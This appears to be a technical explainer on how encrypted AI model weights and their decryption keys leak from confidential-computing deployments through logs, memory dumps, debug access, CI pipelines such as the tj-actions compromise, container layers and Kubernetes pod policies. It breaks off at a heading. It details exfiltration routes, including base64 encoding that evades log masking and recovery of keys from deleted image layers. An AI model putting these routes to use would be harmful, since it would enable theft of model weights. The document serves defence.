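# Leakage of decryption keys and plaintext model weights through logs, crash dumps and debug access

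## How an encrypted model is unlocked and where plaintext then exists

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them who knows the model's architecture can run the model without its owner. To run a model on somebody else's hardware, in a cloud or a customer's data centre, the owner can keep the stored weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine that has proved which software it runs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell Technologies and SpaceXAI among the companies that protect proprietary weights with such hardware.

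The machine provides its proof before it receives the key. After that, its software holds both the key and the decrypted weights. Ordinary software writes logs, dumps its memory when it crashes and lets engineers attach debuggers, and any of these can leak the key or the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judges that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet usable at the scale of AI inference, so the owner has to let the weights be decrypted somewhere.

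The model is decrypted inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read its memory. A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE, for example with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The operating system and programs inside it are the guest. The host is the physical machine, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and its operator, and the design treats all of these as untrusted. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how the processor decrypts data as it arrives from RAM, using a key specific to that workload, operates on it in plaintext, and encrypts it again before sending it back.

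When a TEE starts, the processor records a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the starting software and settings. The processor also supplies a signed statement of that measurement, called an attestation. A remote party checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer and that the measurement matches the value it expects. Once the attestation passes, a service called the key broker releases the weight key, the symmetric key that decrypts the stored weights.

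### One model load, step by step

NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on self-hosted machines, last updated in June 2026, describes a model load roughly as follows.

The owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to the broker. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted file can be stored in the virtual machine's image, on mounted storage, or on a service that the guest fetches it from after boot. None of these places needs to be trustworthy, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who fully controls the storage.

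The host boots the guest from an image that the owner has built. The image normally contains no secrets, because the host handles it before any protection applies and, as ANSSI points out, could read anything in it. The key therefore has to arrive later, over the network.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps for releasing the weight key. A verifier sends the guest a nonce, a random number used once, so that nobody can replay an old response. The guest collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to that nonce, and the verifier checks it against reference values. If everything matches, the broker sends the weight key over a secure channel. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version, the attestation includes a fresh public key, and the broker encrypts the weight key with it so that the host can relay the message but not decrypt it.

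Many systems add envelope encryption, in which a master key encrypts the weight key. The master key stays at the broker, but the weight key, which decrypts the file, still ends up in the guest.

The guest reads the encrypted file and decrypts it into main memory. GPU programmers call this "host memory", but in a confidential VM the pages belong to the guest, and the host can read only ciphertext. NVIDIA's design also allows the guest to write the decrypted weights to its own encrypted storage if policy permits, and inference software may make further copies.

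The weights then have to reach the GPU, which cannot access the guest's protected pages, so the guest encrypts them again with a session key it shares with the GPU and places the result in a staging buffer in unprotected memory. The GPU copies the data in and decrypts it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that this buffer only ever holds encrypted data.

The weights are plaintext again inside the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs how the H100's protections work, explains that a GPU can process only plaintext. Sources differ on whether the GPU's memory chips hold ciphertext. *CloakLM* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as protecting their memory by access control alone, because encrypting it would slow every read of the weights too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance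 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists GPU memory among the places where the weights stay encrypted. The difference matters for someone probing the chips but much less for leaks through software, because a program with legitimate access to that memory reads plaintext either way.

Once the service starts answering requests, it no longer needs the weight key, but the key stays in the guest's memory until something overwrites it. Nertney describes session keys that disappear when the virtual machine ends or the GPU resets, and firmware that scrubs the GPU's memory during a reset. NVIDIA's design leaves the guest to clean up any temporary readable files.

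| Stage | Copies of the weight key | Copies of the plaintext weights | Who can read a plaintext copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file in storage | Owner's key system or broker | The owner's original, unless destroyed | The owner; the storage operator has only ciphertext |
| Boot and attestation | As before | As before | As before; the guest has no secret yet |
| Key release | Broker, guest memory | As before | For the key: the broker's operator and privileged guest software |
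| Decryption | Broker, guest memory | Main memory of the guest, perhaps its encrypted disk | Privileged guest software |
| Copy to the GPU | Broker, guest memory | Main memory and GPU memory | Privileged guest software and code running on the GPU; the host sees ciphertext in the staging buffer |
| Serving | Broker, and guest memory until overwritten | GPU memory, and main memory until overwritten | As in the previous stage |
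| After shutdown | Broker, and any copy that left the guest | The owner's original, and any copy that left the guest | Whoever holds the logs, dumps or disks |

The table lists the broker's operator because it affects who can change the release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the broker is the cloud provider's own key service, a thief with the model owner's administrator account can edit that policy and decrypt the weights without accessing the guest.

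### Why a valid attestation does not prevent a leak

A matching measurement shows that the running software is the approved build, but not that the build keeps the key secret. If the approved build prints its configuration at startup, including the key, attestation still passes and the broker releases the key, as its policy requires. Attestation also passes if the approved image leaves a debugging port open.

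Attestation prevents an operator from swapping in a server that uploads the weights if the measurement covers everything that runs, but that condition is hard to meet. ANSSI notes that a host can add memory pages after startup that never enter the attestation report, so the first piece of measured code has to verify whatever it launches next. The agency found no cloud offering for confidential VMs in which a customer could audit the whole chain.

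Timing also limits the check. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. A crash and memory dump three days later would come long after the broker's decision.

Memory encryption also does not protect data that the guest itself sends out. It protects RAM from readers outside the TEE, but the guest's own programs read plaintext and can copy it anywhere they have permission to write. Disks and network cards cannot access protected pages, so the guest has to place outgoing data in memory that the host can read. Gu and colleagues describe the usual remedy, in which the guest first encrypts the data in software, with LUKS (Linux's disk encryption) for disks and TLS for network traffic. If a program skips that step, the host gets plaintext. Even with TLS, the receiving log server decrypts each log line and stores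 it.

A confidential pod is a group of containers that runs inside a confidential VM. According to Red Hat's *How to debug confidential containers securely* (2025), an administrator who dumps the pod's memory from the host gets an encrypted blob or a file of zeros, but nothing stops the pod from opening a connection to the outside.

Whoever writes the guest software is therefore responsible for the output. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* makes the model provider responsible for keeping secrets out of debug traces and lets the platform operator decide whether to collect them. This split is awkward because the TEE exists to keep the operator out. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access plaintext weights to be inside the attested boundary, and a log collector on the host is outside it.

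A code review before anyone approves a build's measurement can catch a build that prints keys. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) includes such an audit in its two highest security levels, which are meant for models whose theft would be most dangerous. At those levels, the code in the TEE must be fixed in advance, signed, and audited to make sure it does not leak the weights. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reviewed a WhatsApp service that summarises messages inside confidential VMs, and they examined its logging and VM configuration as ways for data to get out. The secrets in that service were chat messages, but a weight key can leak through logs in the same way.

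### 140 gigabytes and 32 bytes

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each has 140 GB of weights. A 256-bit key that decrypts them is 32 bytes, or 44 characters in base64, the usual way of writing binary data as text. The key fits in one log line with room for a timestamp and an error message.

Copying the 140 GB of weights over a 1 Gbit/s link takes at least 1,120 seconds, or almost 19 minutes, while the 44-character key takes about a third of a microsecond. A thief could easily wait 19 minutes, but the transfer would saturate the link for that whole time, which the owner can watch for or make impossible. Capping the link at 10 Mbit/s lengthens the transfer to 31 hours, though no practical cap would stop the key. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on the slowness of large transfers when it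 argues that a cable's limited throughput can rule out the theft of large amounts of data even after other protections have failed.

Someone who finds a leaked key also needs the encrypted file. The storage operator already has it, as does anyone who has broken into the storage. They can copy the file at leisure, without causing unusual traffic from the guest, and decrypt it on their own machine, where no attestation is required. A thief may also steal the file before finding the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this threat as "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a thief keeps stolen ciphertext until they find a way to decrypt it, such as a key in an old log archive.

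Revoking a key doesn't undo a leak. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model provider disables a key and the guest must then fail to decrypt the model at its next start. Disabling the key stops the broker from releasing it again, but a key that has already reached a log still decrypts every copy of the file encrypted under it. The owner has to encrypt the weights again with a new key, and even then anyone who has the leaked key and kept the old file can decrypt it.

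### Four kinds of route

Physical attacks and side channels differ from leaks through logs and dumps because they defeat the TEE's isolation itself. A physical attacker tampers with the machine or probes its wiring, while a side-channel attacker infers secrets from traces such as memory access patterns or interrupt timing. The defences are firmware updates, new hardware and locked rooms. These attacks are serious enough that ANSSI advises against relying on confidential computing when the provider may be actively hostile. Logs and dumps can leak secrets even when the TEE has no flaw, and better hardware would not prevent this.

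The software routes fall into four kinds:

- Output the program writes. This covers log lines, error messages, traces, and decrypted files saved to disk. A log is far more likely to give away the key than the weights, simply because of size. The program need not be the guest's, either: a build script that handles the key can print it before any TEE has started.
- Snapshots of memory. A core dump holds a process's memory at the moment it crashed, and a heap dump holds a running program's dynamically allocated memory, made on request for debugging. Swap, the disk space to which an operating system moves memory pages when RAM runs short, produces the same result piecemeal. A snapshot can contain the key and the weights together.
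- Live access for debugging, such as a shell in the guest, an attached debugger, a profiler or a TEE started in debug mode. Whoever has it can look for whatever the program holds at that moment. NVIDIA's acceptance tests have someone try SSH, the console, a debugger and a memory dump from the hypervisor, and none of these may expose the model or the key.
- Residue, meaning data that stays readable in memory after the program that used it has finished. The reader here is usually the next program to receive the same memory, and what it finds may be only fragments.

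## Keys in build systems, repositories and container images: the tj-actions compromise

A weight key exists before any TEE starts, because somebody has to encrypt the weights first. In a company that releases models regularly, this may well be done by the build system, the machines that automatically test and package software whenever its code changes. A build job that encrypts a model has the weight key in memory while it runs, or has a credential that can fetch the key. Build jobs usually run outside any TEE, alongside a lot of code that other people wrote.

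In March 2025 an attacker used one such piece of borrowed code to extract secrets from build jobs on GitHub, a site that hosts source code. The secrets were credentials such as access tokens and cloud credentials, not weight keys, but a weight key stored as a secret for a build job would have leaked in the same way.

### From one token to the next

GitHub Actions is a service that runs build jobs for projects hosted on GitHub. A project describes the job in a workflow file, and a temporary machine called a runner carries it out. Workflows can include steps that other people have published, which GitHub calls actions. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a code change has touched. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025).

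A workflow usually refers to an action by a version tag such as v39. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can point the tag at a different commit (a saved state of the code), and every workflow that uses the tag then runs the new code. A workflow can instead refer to a commit by its hash, which always identifies the same code.

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, traces the attack to November 2024. A maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java code, was having trouble with a workflow and put their personal access token into it, which works much like a password for their GitHub account. On 6 December the attacker submitted a code change to the project, and the workflow ran the attacker's code with access to the token.

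The token still worked three months later, on 11 March 2025, when the attacker used it to invite a throwaway account into SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later that account added a malicious workflow on a new branch and deleted the branch within a second. The workflow ran anyway and collected all the repository's secrets. One of these was the token of a person who also maintained reviewdog, a group of code-review actions.

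The attacker used this token to point a tag of reviewdog/action-setup at malicious code, and the tag stayed that way for just under two hours. The build jobs of tj-actions/changed-files used another action that depended on reviewdog/action-setup. One of those jobs ran the malicious code, which gave the attacker a token with write access to tj-actions/changed-files.

### Coinbase first, then everybody

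The first target appears to have been the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its open-source project agentkit, a framework that lets AI agents carry out blockchain transactions, had started using tj-actions/changed-files on 7 March. On 14 March at 15:10 UTC, agentkit's workflow ran a version of the action that the attacker had written for that repository, and the workflow leaked a token with write access. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37. Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other Coinbase asset.

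Twenty minutes after the deletion, the attacker targeted every other user of the action by pointing its version tags to a single malicious commit. Esler (2025), in a message to an Openwall mailing list, puts the change at 16:57:45 UTC and counts 361 affected tags. Projects that had deliberately stayed on an old release therefore received the malicious code too.

A runner holds a job's secrets in the memory of one of its processes so that it can supply them to the job. The malicious code downloaded a script that read this process's memory, picked out the values marked as secret, encoded them and printed the result in the build log. If the repository was public, anyone could read that log.

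Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells a tool that monitors the network traffic of build jobs. The tool flagged a connection to an unexpected address on the same day. A person reading the logs could easily have missed the attack. GitGuardian, which scans for leaked secrets, compared two runs of one workflow that were a few minutes apart. The malicious code ran in the second but found no secrets, and the only visible trace was two empty lines.

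GitHub removed the action and had restored a clean version by 17 March (Stiliadis, *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack*, 2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tracks the compromise as CVE-2025-30066 and lists version 46.0.1 as fixed (*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files*, 2025). The exposed secrets included cloud access keys, GitHub tokens, tokens for publishing JavaScript packages, and private RSA keys. Removing the malicious code did not remove secrets already in the logs, so the owner of each repository had to delete those logs.

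Most of the 23,000 repositories probably leaked nothing. The security firm Endor Labs examined 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. According to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*, 614 of them ran the affected workflow in the relevant period and 218 printed secrets. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* adds that there was no evidence at the time that anyone had collected the leaked data.

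In its own count, GitGuardian started from about 14,000 repositories, found 1,104 workflow runs during the attack and saw signs of the malicious code in 276 of them. Owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, so the count may miss some leaks. Of the 603 secrets GitGuardian found, 466 were temporary GitHub tokens, which expire when the job ends or after 24 hours. The rest included Amazon cloud keys and passwords for Docker Hub, a public library of software packages. GitGuardian tested the secrets and could confirm only 1% as still valid.

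A leaked weight key would have done more lasting harm, since its owner cannot cancel it the way an online service cancels a token.

Nobody has explained why the attacker used public logs after months of careful work. Unit 42 lists this among its open questions. GitGuardian points out that logs are a slow way to collect tokens that expire within hours, and suspects that the attacker was targeting one particular repository rather than attempting a mass theft.

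### Why masking did not catch the secrets

GitHub normally masks secrets in build logs. The runner has a list of the job's secret values and replaces any that appear in the output with asterisks. This works when a script prints a password unchanged by mistake, but GitHub's *Secrets* warns that the redaction is not guaranteed, because a program can transform a secret in many ways before printing it.

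This attack encoded the secrets twice in base64, which anyone can reverse without a password. For example, the secret "key" would become "a2V5" after one encoding and "YTJWNQ==" after two, so a filter that searches the log for "key" would not find it.

GitHub could also mask base64 versions of a secret, but this is difficult because base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, so the same secret comes out differently depending on the text before it. An attacker could also use another encoding or print the secret one character at a time.

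The same gap can leak a weight key by accident. Suppose a team stores its 32-byte key in base64, and a debugging line prints the raw bytes in hexadecimal. The two strings don't match, so the key appears in full in the log. If the job fetches the key from a key service partway through, the key isn't on the runner's list unless the workflow adds it. GitHub tells users to register such values themselves.

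### How a key gets into a container image

Many build jobs produce a container image, which packages a program with all the files it needs. A build file, usually called a Dockerfile, lists the steps for building it. The image consists of layers, each of which stores the changes that a step made to the file system (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023, *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*). The finished image goes to a registry such as Docker Hub. Whoever runs the image downloads all the layers, and Docker merges them into one file system.

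Keys often get into container images because somebody copies a whole directory. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, describes developers who keep passwords and keys in a file called `.env` during development. The build file then copies the entire project folder, including `.env`, into the image.

Secrets can also leak through build arguments, the values a person passes to a build when starting it, such as a password for downloading a private library. Docker can record these seemingly temporary values in the image's history, where anyone who has the image can look them up. Secrets written directly into the build file can end up in the same metadata. Environment variables set in the build file are even easier to get, because Docker lets people download the small configuration file that contains them without the rest of the image.

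Deleting a key at the end of the build doesn't necessarily help either. This build file copies a weight key into an image and then removes it:

```
FROM debian:12
COPY weight.key /tmp/weight.key
RUN rm /tmp/weight.key
```

(A real one would use the key for something in between.) The second line creates a layer that contains the key. The third line creates another layer, which records only that the file is gone. A developer who starts a container from this image won't find the key in `/tmp`. But the registry still stores the layer that contains it, and anyone who can download the image can unpack that layer separately. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, scanned Docker Hub layer by layer to recover files like this.

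Attestation would not detect the mistake, because the owner has approved this image. Unless the owner has encrypted the image, the host can read the key from the layer before the guest starts.

### What the scans count

Several groups have searched public images and repositories for secrets. Their results range from 199 secrets to almost 29 million, largely because they count different things.

Dahlmanns and colleagues provide a baseline from 2022. They searched images from Docker Hub and from 8,076 private registries open to the internet for text that looked like known types of secret, then filtered out examples and test keys. For ethical reasons, they did not test the passwords or tokens for online services ("API secrets"), but they could check private keys without using them by looking for servers that presented the matching public key.

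For the security company Flare, Morag scanned images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025 for 15 types of secret, including keys for AI services. Pagani and Ivanov, of the security company Binarly, searched more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts. Where they could, they checked whether each credential they found still worked by sending a harmless request to the service.

Two other scans examined GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers everything people published there in 2025. The cloud security firm Wiz checked 50 leading AI companies from a Forbes list, searching old versions of code, deleted copies of repositories, build logs and employees' accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* gives the overall result.

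| Scan | What it searched | What it found | Did it test the secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171 container images | 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets, in 8.5% of the images | Not the API secrets; 740 of the private keys were in use, on 275,269 servers |
| Morag | Docker Hub images uploaded in November 2025 | 10,456 images with at least one secret; almost 4,000 AI keys | Says so, but does not describe the test |
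| Pagani and Ivanov | Over 90,000 Docker Hub accounts | 98,816 possible secrets | Yes, for some types; 199 worked |
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub commits of 2025 | 28,649,024 new secrets, of which 1,275,105 were for AI services | In part; it also retests older secrets that once worked |
| Wiz, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine | GitHub data of 50 AI companies and their staff | Secrets from 65% of the companies | Yes, it counts only verified secrets |

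Testing whether candidate secrets work can greatly reduce the count. Pagani and Ivanov confirmed only 0.2% of their candidates, more than 50,000 of which came from seven files of application data. The 199 they confirmed are a minimum, because they could test only certain types, and some tokens had probably worked when the image first came out. Still, their 81 working AI credentials are far fewer than Flare's almost 4,000 AI keys. Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* describes another scan, with over 100,000 valid secrets reported in 15 million images. The scans cover different images and secret types, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from testing.

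The private keys that Dahlmanns and colleagues found are also a poor guide to how a weight key would leak. About 30% of them were generated automatically when a build step installed an SSH server. Most API secrets, by contrast, came from files copied into the image, and a weight key would probably end up in an image the same way.

Wiz's result is the most relevant to model weights. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* quotes Wiz researcher Shay Berkovich saying that some of the leaks could have exposed private models. Encrypting the weights would help in such a case, unless the key had also leaked. One company with 14 members and no public repositories had leaked secrets, while another with 60 public repositories had not, so having little public code did not guarantee safety.

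None of these figures is an estimate of how many weight keys have leaked. Scanners mostly recognise secrets by their format, such as the fixed letters at the start of a GitHub token. A weight key is 32 random bytes and looks like many other random strings. Pagani and Ivanov found 695,376 strings of this general kind and needed a language model to judge from the surrounding text which were real secrets. They trained a small one to run offline, so that no working credentials would leave their machines. On 100 hand-checked cases, it found 94% of the real secrets with few false alarms. Testing a suspected weight key would still require the encrypted model, because no online service can check it.

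### Build attacks in 2026

Attackers moved version tags again in 2026, this time in the GitHub Action for Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* reports that they pointed 76 of the action's 77 release tags at code that steals credentials. A team that packages an inference server may well run such a scanner in the same job that builds the image, where the scanner could read any secrets the job holds.

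In April somebody used valid credentials of the security company Checkmarx to replace images of its scanner KICS on Docker Hub. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026), the altered program still scanned files, but also encrypted the results and sent them to the attacker. This theft is harder to spot than the tj-actions leak because no secrets appear in a log. Another campaign that year, described in ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories*, also targeted credentials through GitHub Actions workflows.

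### Using a key without the broker

Anyone who has the encrypted weight file and gets its key from a build log or an image layer can decrypt the weights without passing attestation. The key broker's records will contain nothing unusual, because the attacker never requested the key from the broker.

Other build secrets can lead to the weights less directly:

- A cloud credential may allow its holder to request the weight key. If the build job encrypts models outside a TEE, the key service has to accept that job without attestation, and it will accept a thief with the same credential.
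- A token with write access to the source code allows an attacker to add a line that logs the key. If the owner overlooks the line and approves the new build, attestation passes.
- A password for the image registry allows an attacker to replace the finished image. Attestation does help here. If the measurement covers the image, it no longer matches and the broker refuses to release the key.

The tj-actions leak exposed credentials of all three general types. Stiliadis also warns that companies sometimes share registry passwords between public and private projects, so a leak from a public build log can endanger private software.

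### Remedies and their limits

**Short-lived identity tokens.** A workflow can prove its identity to the cloud provider through the OpenID Connect standard and receive a credential that soon expires, instead of storing a permanent cloud password. This would have made many of the leaked tj-actions secrets useless within hours. An attacker who acts quickly can still use a leaked credential before it expires. Pagani and Ivanov found images that became public before the build job had finished, while the tokens inside them still worked, and each new build could publish a fresh token. Short-lived credentials also don't protect the key that decrypts the weights once the job has fetched it, because that key never expires.

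**Build-time secret mounts.** Docker can mount a secret file for a single build step without storing it in a layer, which would fix the three-line example above. The step can still print the secret or copy it into its output, and Pagani and Ivanov found build tokens inside compiled programs. A mount also doesn't protect against malicious code that reads the runner's memory. Morag recommends supplying secrets only when the container runs, through environment variables. For a confidential pod, this is safe only if the host cannot see those variables.

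**Pinned actions.** Pinning an action to a commit hash protects a workflow when somebody moves the action's tag. OX Security notes that users who did this were safe from the tj-actions attack unless they updated to the malicious commit while it was available. But only 30% of the workflow changes that GitGuardian examined used a commit hash. Pinning also doesn't protect against changes in the action's own dependencies, which it may refer to by movable tags. The attacker got from reviewdog to tj-actions through such a dependency, and Stiliadis warns that a simple code search can miss these indirect dependencies.

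Owners have to replace leaked secrets, but many don't. Morag found that about a quarter of developers removed an exposed secret from their image within a day or two, but most of those developers left the secret valid. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. Replacing a weight key also means encrypting the model again, so it is probably easier to prevent the leak by giving the encryption its own build job, with no third-party actions and a log that few people can read, or by running that job inside a TEE as well.

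## What the host can read from a confidential pod: manifests, environment variables, logs and exec

Even if the owner keeps every secret out of the container image, the running program still needs the weight key. Many companies run inference servers on Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines and groups them into pods. Whoever deploys a pod describes it in a manifest, a text file that lists the images to run, their start commands and their settings. A cluster administrator can normally read the manifest, see what the containers print and open a shell inside them.

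A confidential pod is meant to keep its data hidden from the administrator. The open-source project Confidential Containers develops software for such pods, and Red Hat includes it in OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes. The security company Edgeless Systems makes a similar product called Contrast. All of them build on Kata Containers, which runs each pod in its own virtual machine.

When Red Hat announced version 1.13 of its software, it promised that neither the host nor the cluster administrator ever sees model weights in plaintext. Memory encryption supports that promise only while the weights are in memory. The host still creates the pod and collects its output, so the key that decrypts the weights can pass through the host on its way into the pod or end up in a log on the host.

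### From manifest to running container

Suppose an inference server expects its weight key in an environment variable, a named text value that a program receives when it starts. Part of the manifest might look like this:

```
env:
  - name: LOG_LEVEL
    value: "error"
  - name: WEIGHT_KEY
    valueFrom:
      secretKeyRef:
        name: model-secrets
        key: weight-key
```

The second variable refers to a Kubernetes Secret, an object that stores passwords and keys separately from the manifest. Someone who reads this manifest learns the Secret's name but not its value. If the owner had written the key directly into the manifest, anyone allowed to view the pod could read it. *Confidential Containers*, an undated set of design slides, notes that users do put secrets straight into the manifest, or pass them through environment variables.

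The owner sends the manifest and the Secret to the cluster's control plane, which stores both in a database. A Secret is only base64-encoded text, and Confidential DevHub's *Attestation* points out that anyone with administrator access to the cluster can read it.

The control plane then assigns the pod to a machine, where Kubernetes software looks up the Secret and fills in the value of `WEIGHT_KEY`. This puts the key in ordinary host memory and can happen before a confidential VM exists.

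Next, the Kata runtime, a program on the host, starts the confidential VM and sends a request to the Kata agent, the program inside the VM that manages containers for the host. The request contains the command, arguments and all the environment variables that the agent uses to start the container. Encrypting the request would not hide these values from the host, because the host wrote it.

Command-line arguments take the same route. An ordinary Secret that the manifest mounts as a file does too, because the host has to supply the file's contents.

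The key has therefore reached the guest without attestation. Even if the guest later attests successfully and receives other secrets from the key broker, the host already has this key.

### Environment variables and arguments inside the guest

Other programs in the guest can often read these values too. Linux provides information about each running process as files in the `/proc` directory. By default, any user can read a process's command-line arguments there, while access to its environment variables is limited to the user running the process and the administrator account, root. A key is therefore more exposed in an argument than in an environment variable.

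A container normally sees only its own processes in `/proc`, but a manifest can make all the containers in a pod share one view. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on bare-metal servers* does this in an example that encrypts a pod's disk. A helper container receives the disk passphrase in an environment variable. The application container runs with full privileges and reaches the disk through the helper's entry in `/proc`, so it can very likely also read the passphrase there.

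A key can also spread through child processes. When a program starts another program, the child inherits all the environment variables unless the parent removes them. An inference server that calls an outside tool to convert images would pass `WEIGHT_KEY` to that tool, although the tool doesn't need the key. Deleting the variable after startup protects later child processes, but the original value often stays readable in `/proc`.

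Error reports can then carry the key out of the guest. Many error-reporting tools record a program's environment variables and arguments, because wrong settings are a common cause of failures. If the tool prints its report, the key appears in the container's log. If it sends the report to an outside service, that service's staff may be able to read the key.

### The Kata agent policy

An ordinary Kata agent carries out the host's requests, including requests to open a shell. Red Hat explains in a feature description that confidential containers can't trust the Kata runtime on the host, so the agent has to block every operation that a policy doesn't explicitly allow. The policy is a set of rules written in Rego, and the agent checks each request from the host against it.

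| Request | What it lets the host do | Red Hat's sample policy, version 1.12 | Contrast's generated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadStreamRequest | Read what a container prints | Denied | Allowed by default |
| ExecProcessRequest | Start another process in a container, such as a shell | Denied | Denied |
| WriteStreamRequest | Send input to a container | Denied | Denied |
| CreateContainerRequest | Start a container with a given image, command and variables | Allowed | Allowed only if it matches the manifest |

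These rules can also allow a request only under certain conditions. According to Confidential Containers, a policy can permit only certain commands through ExecProcessRequest or only certain images through CreateContainerRequest.

Red Hat's sample policy doesn't restrict container creation, so on its own it could let the host start any image it chose inside the guest. The owner can prevent this with stricter rules or by turning on optional image signature checks. Contrast is stricter by default. Its command-line tool reads the manifest and generates a policy that fixes each image by its hash and lists the permitted arguments and environment variables. Auditors of WhatsApp's message-summarising service found that extra variables can be dangerous in themselves.

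The host must also be prevented from replacing the policy with a weaker one, and Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes how Contrast 1.26 does this. The policy is part of a configuration document called initdata, which Contrast attaches to the pod as an annotation, a text field in the manifest. The Kata runtime hashes the document and starts the confidential VM with that hash in a field that the processor includes in its attestation (HOSTDATA on AMD processors, MRCONFIGID on Intel's). Inside the VM, another program hashes the document again and compares the two hashes before it passes the policy to the agent.

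If the host changes the policy but keeps the old hash, the comparison inside the VM fails. If it changes both, the comparison succeeds but the attestation contains an unexpected hash, so Contrast's Coordinator, the service that checks attestations, does not issue the pod its certificates.

In Red Hat's version, the owner calculates a value from the initdata hash and registers it with Trustee, which Red Hat (2026) describes as a combined attestation service and key broker. This matters because an annotation can override the default policy for any pod. An administrator could deploy the owner's image with a policy that allows everything. The agent in that pod would then allow every request, and only the broker's check of the initdata would prevent the pod from getting the weight key.

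SetPolicyRequest could undermine the policy's restrictions, because it lets the host replace the policy while the pod is running. The attestation would still contain the hash of the original policy. Red Hat's sample policy for version 1.12 denies the request, but an earlier sample in its 2025 debugging guide allows it, so a team that copies the earlier sample should change that line to deny it.

Contrast's policy checks also have gaps. Edgeless Systems lists several, including that the host can leave out environment variables that were in the manifest, such as `LOG_LEVEL` in the example above. If the server then falls back to detailed logging, it may print things the owner meant to suppress, so the safe setting should be the program's built-in default. The host can also omit whole containers, including one the owner added to filter logs.

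### When the policy contains the secret

Contrast's policy can itself leak a key. The policy has to contain an environment variable's permitted value to check that the host has set the variable correctly. If the manifest takes a variable from a Secret, and the owner includes that Secret in the files given to Contrast's tool, the tool uses its value when it generates the policy.

Edgeless Systems warns that anyone with "get" or "list" permission for pods can retrieve the policy from the annotation, which may reveal values from Secrets.

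This removes the separation Kubernetes normally keeps between access to pods and access to Secrets. The built-in "view" role lets a user read pods but not Secrets, and companies often give such access to developers, monitoring tools and support staff. In the example manifest, these users would ordinarily see only the name `model-secrets`. With Contrast's policy attached, they could decode the annotation and read the weight key. The host could already read the Secret, but many more people may now have access to the key.

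The warning is still in the documentation for version 1.26, and the problem follows from the way the policy works. A policy could in principle store a hash of each secret value instead. This would be safe for a random 32-byte key, but someone could guess a short password by hashing likely candidates. It is simpler to keep the weight key out of the manifest's environment variables.

The same caution applies to everything else in initdata, because the annotation is only compressed and base64-encoded, and anybody who can view the pod can read it. The hash protects the document against changes but doesn't hide its contents. Red Hat's manual nevertheless recommends initdata for "sensitive or workload-specific data" and lists a cryptographic key for authentication as possible content. A public key is fine there, and Confidential Containers suggests including the broker's, but a key that decrypts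 model weights would be exposed.

### How container logs reach the host

Programs in containers usually write their log messages to standard output and standard error. In a confidential pod, the Kata agent holds this output in pipes, which are small buffers in the guest's memory. The Kata runtime on the host repeatedly fetches the contents with ReadStreamRequest. The host then saves them to a log file on its disk, which `kubectl logs` (`oc logs` on OpenShift) reads. Many clusters also copy these files to a central log server, where more people can read them and they may outlast the pod by months.

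Red Hat's manual warns against writing sensitive data to standard output, because someone could capture the data with a memory dump once it leaves the guest's encrypted memory.

ReadStreamRequest applies to a container's whole output. The agent doesn't examine individual lines, so if the policy allows the host to read logs, a single line that accidentally includes a key exposes it. Contrast's own software once printed a secret at its default log level.

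The same manual describes a second route, through which messages from the Kata agent and the guest's system console reach the host's system journal. Denying ReadStreamRequest blocks the containers' output but probably doesn't stop these messages, so an owner who builds a custom guest image also has to check what its system services print.

### From permissive to restrictive defaults

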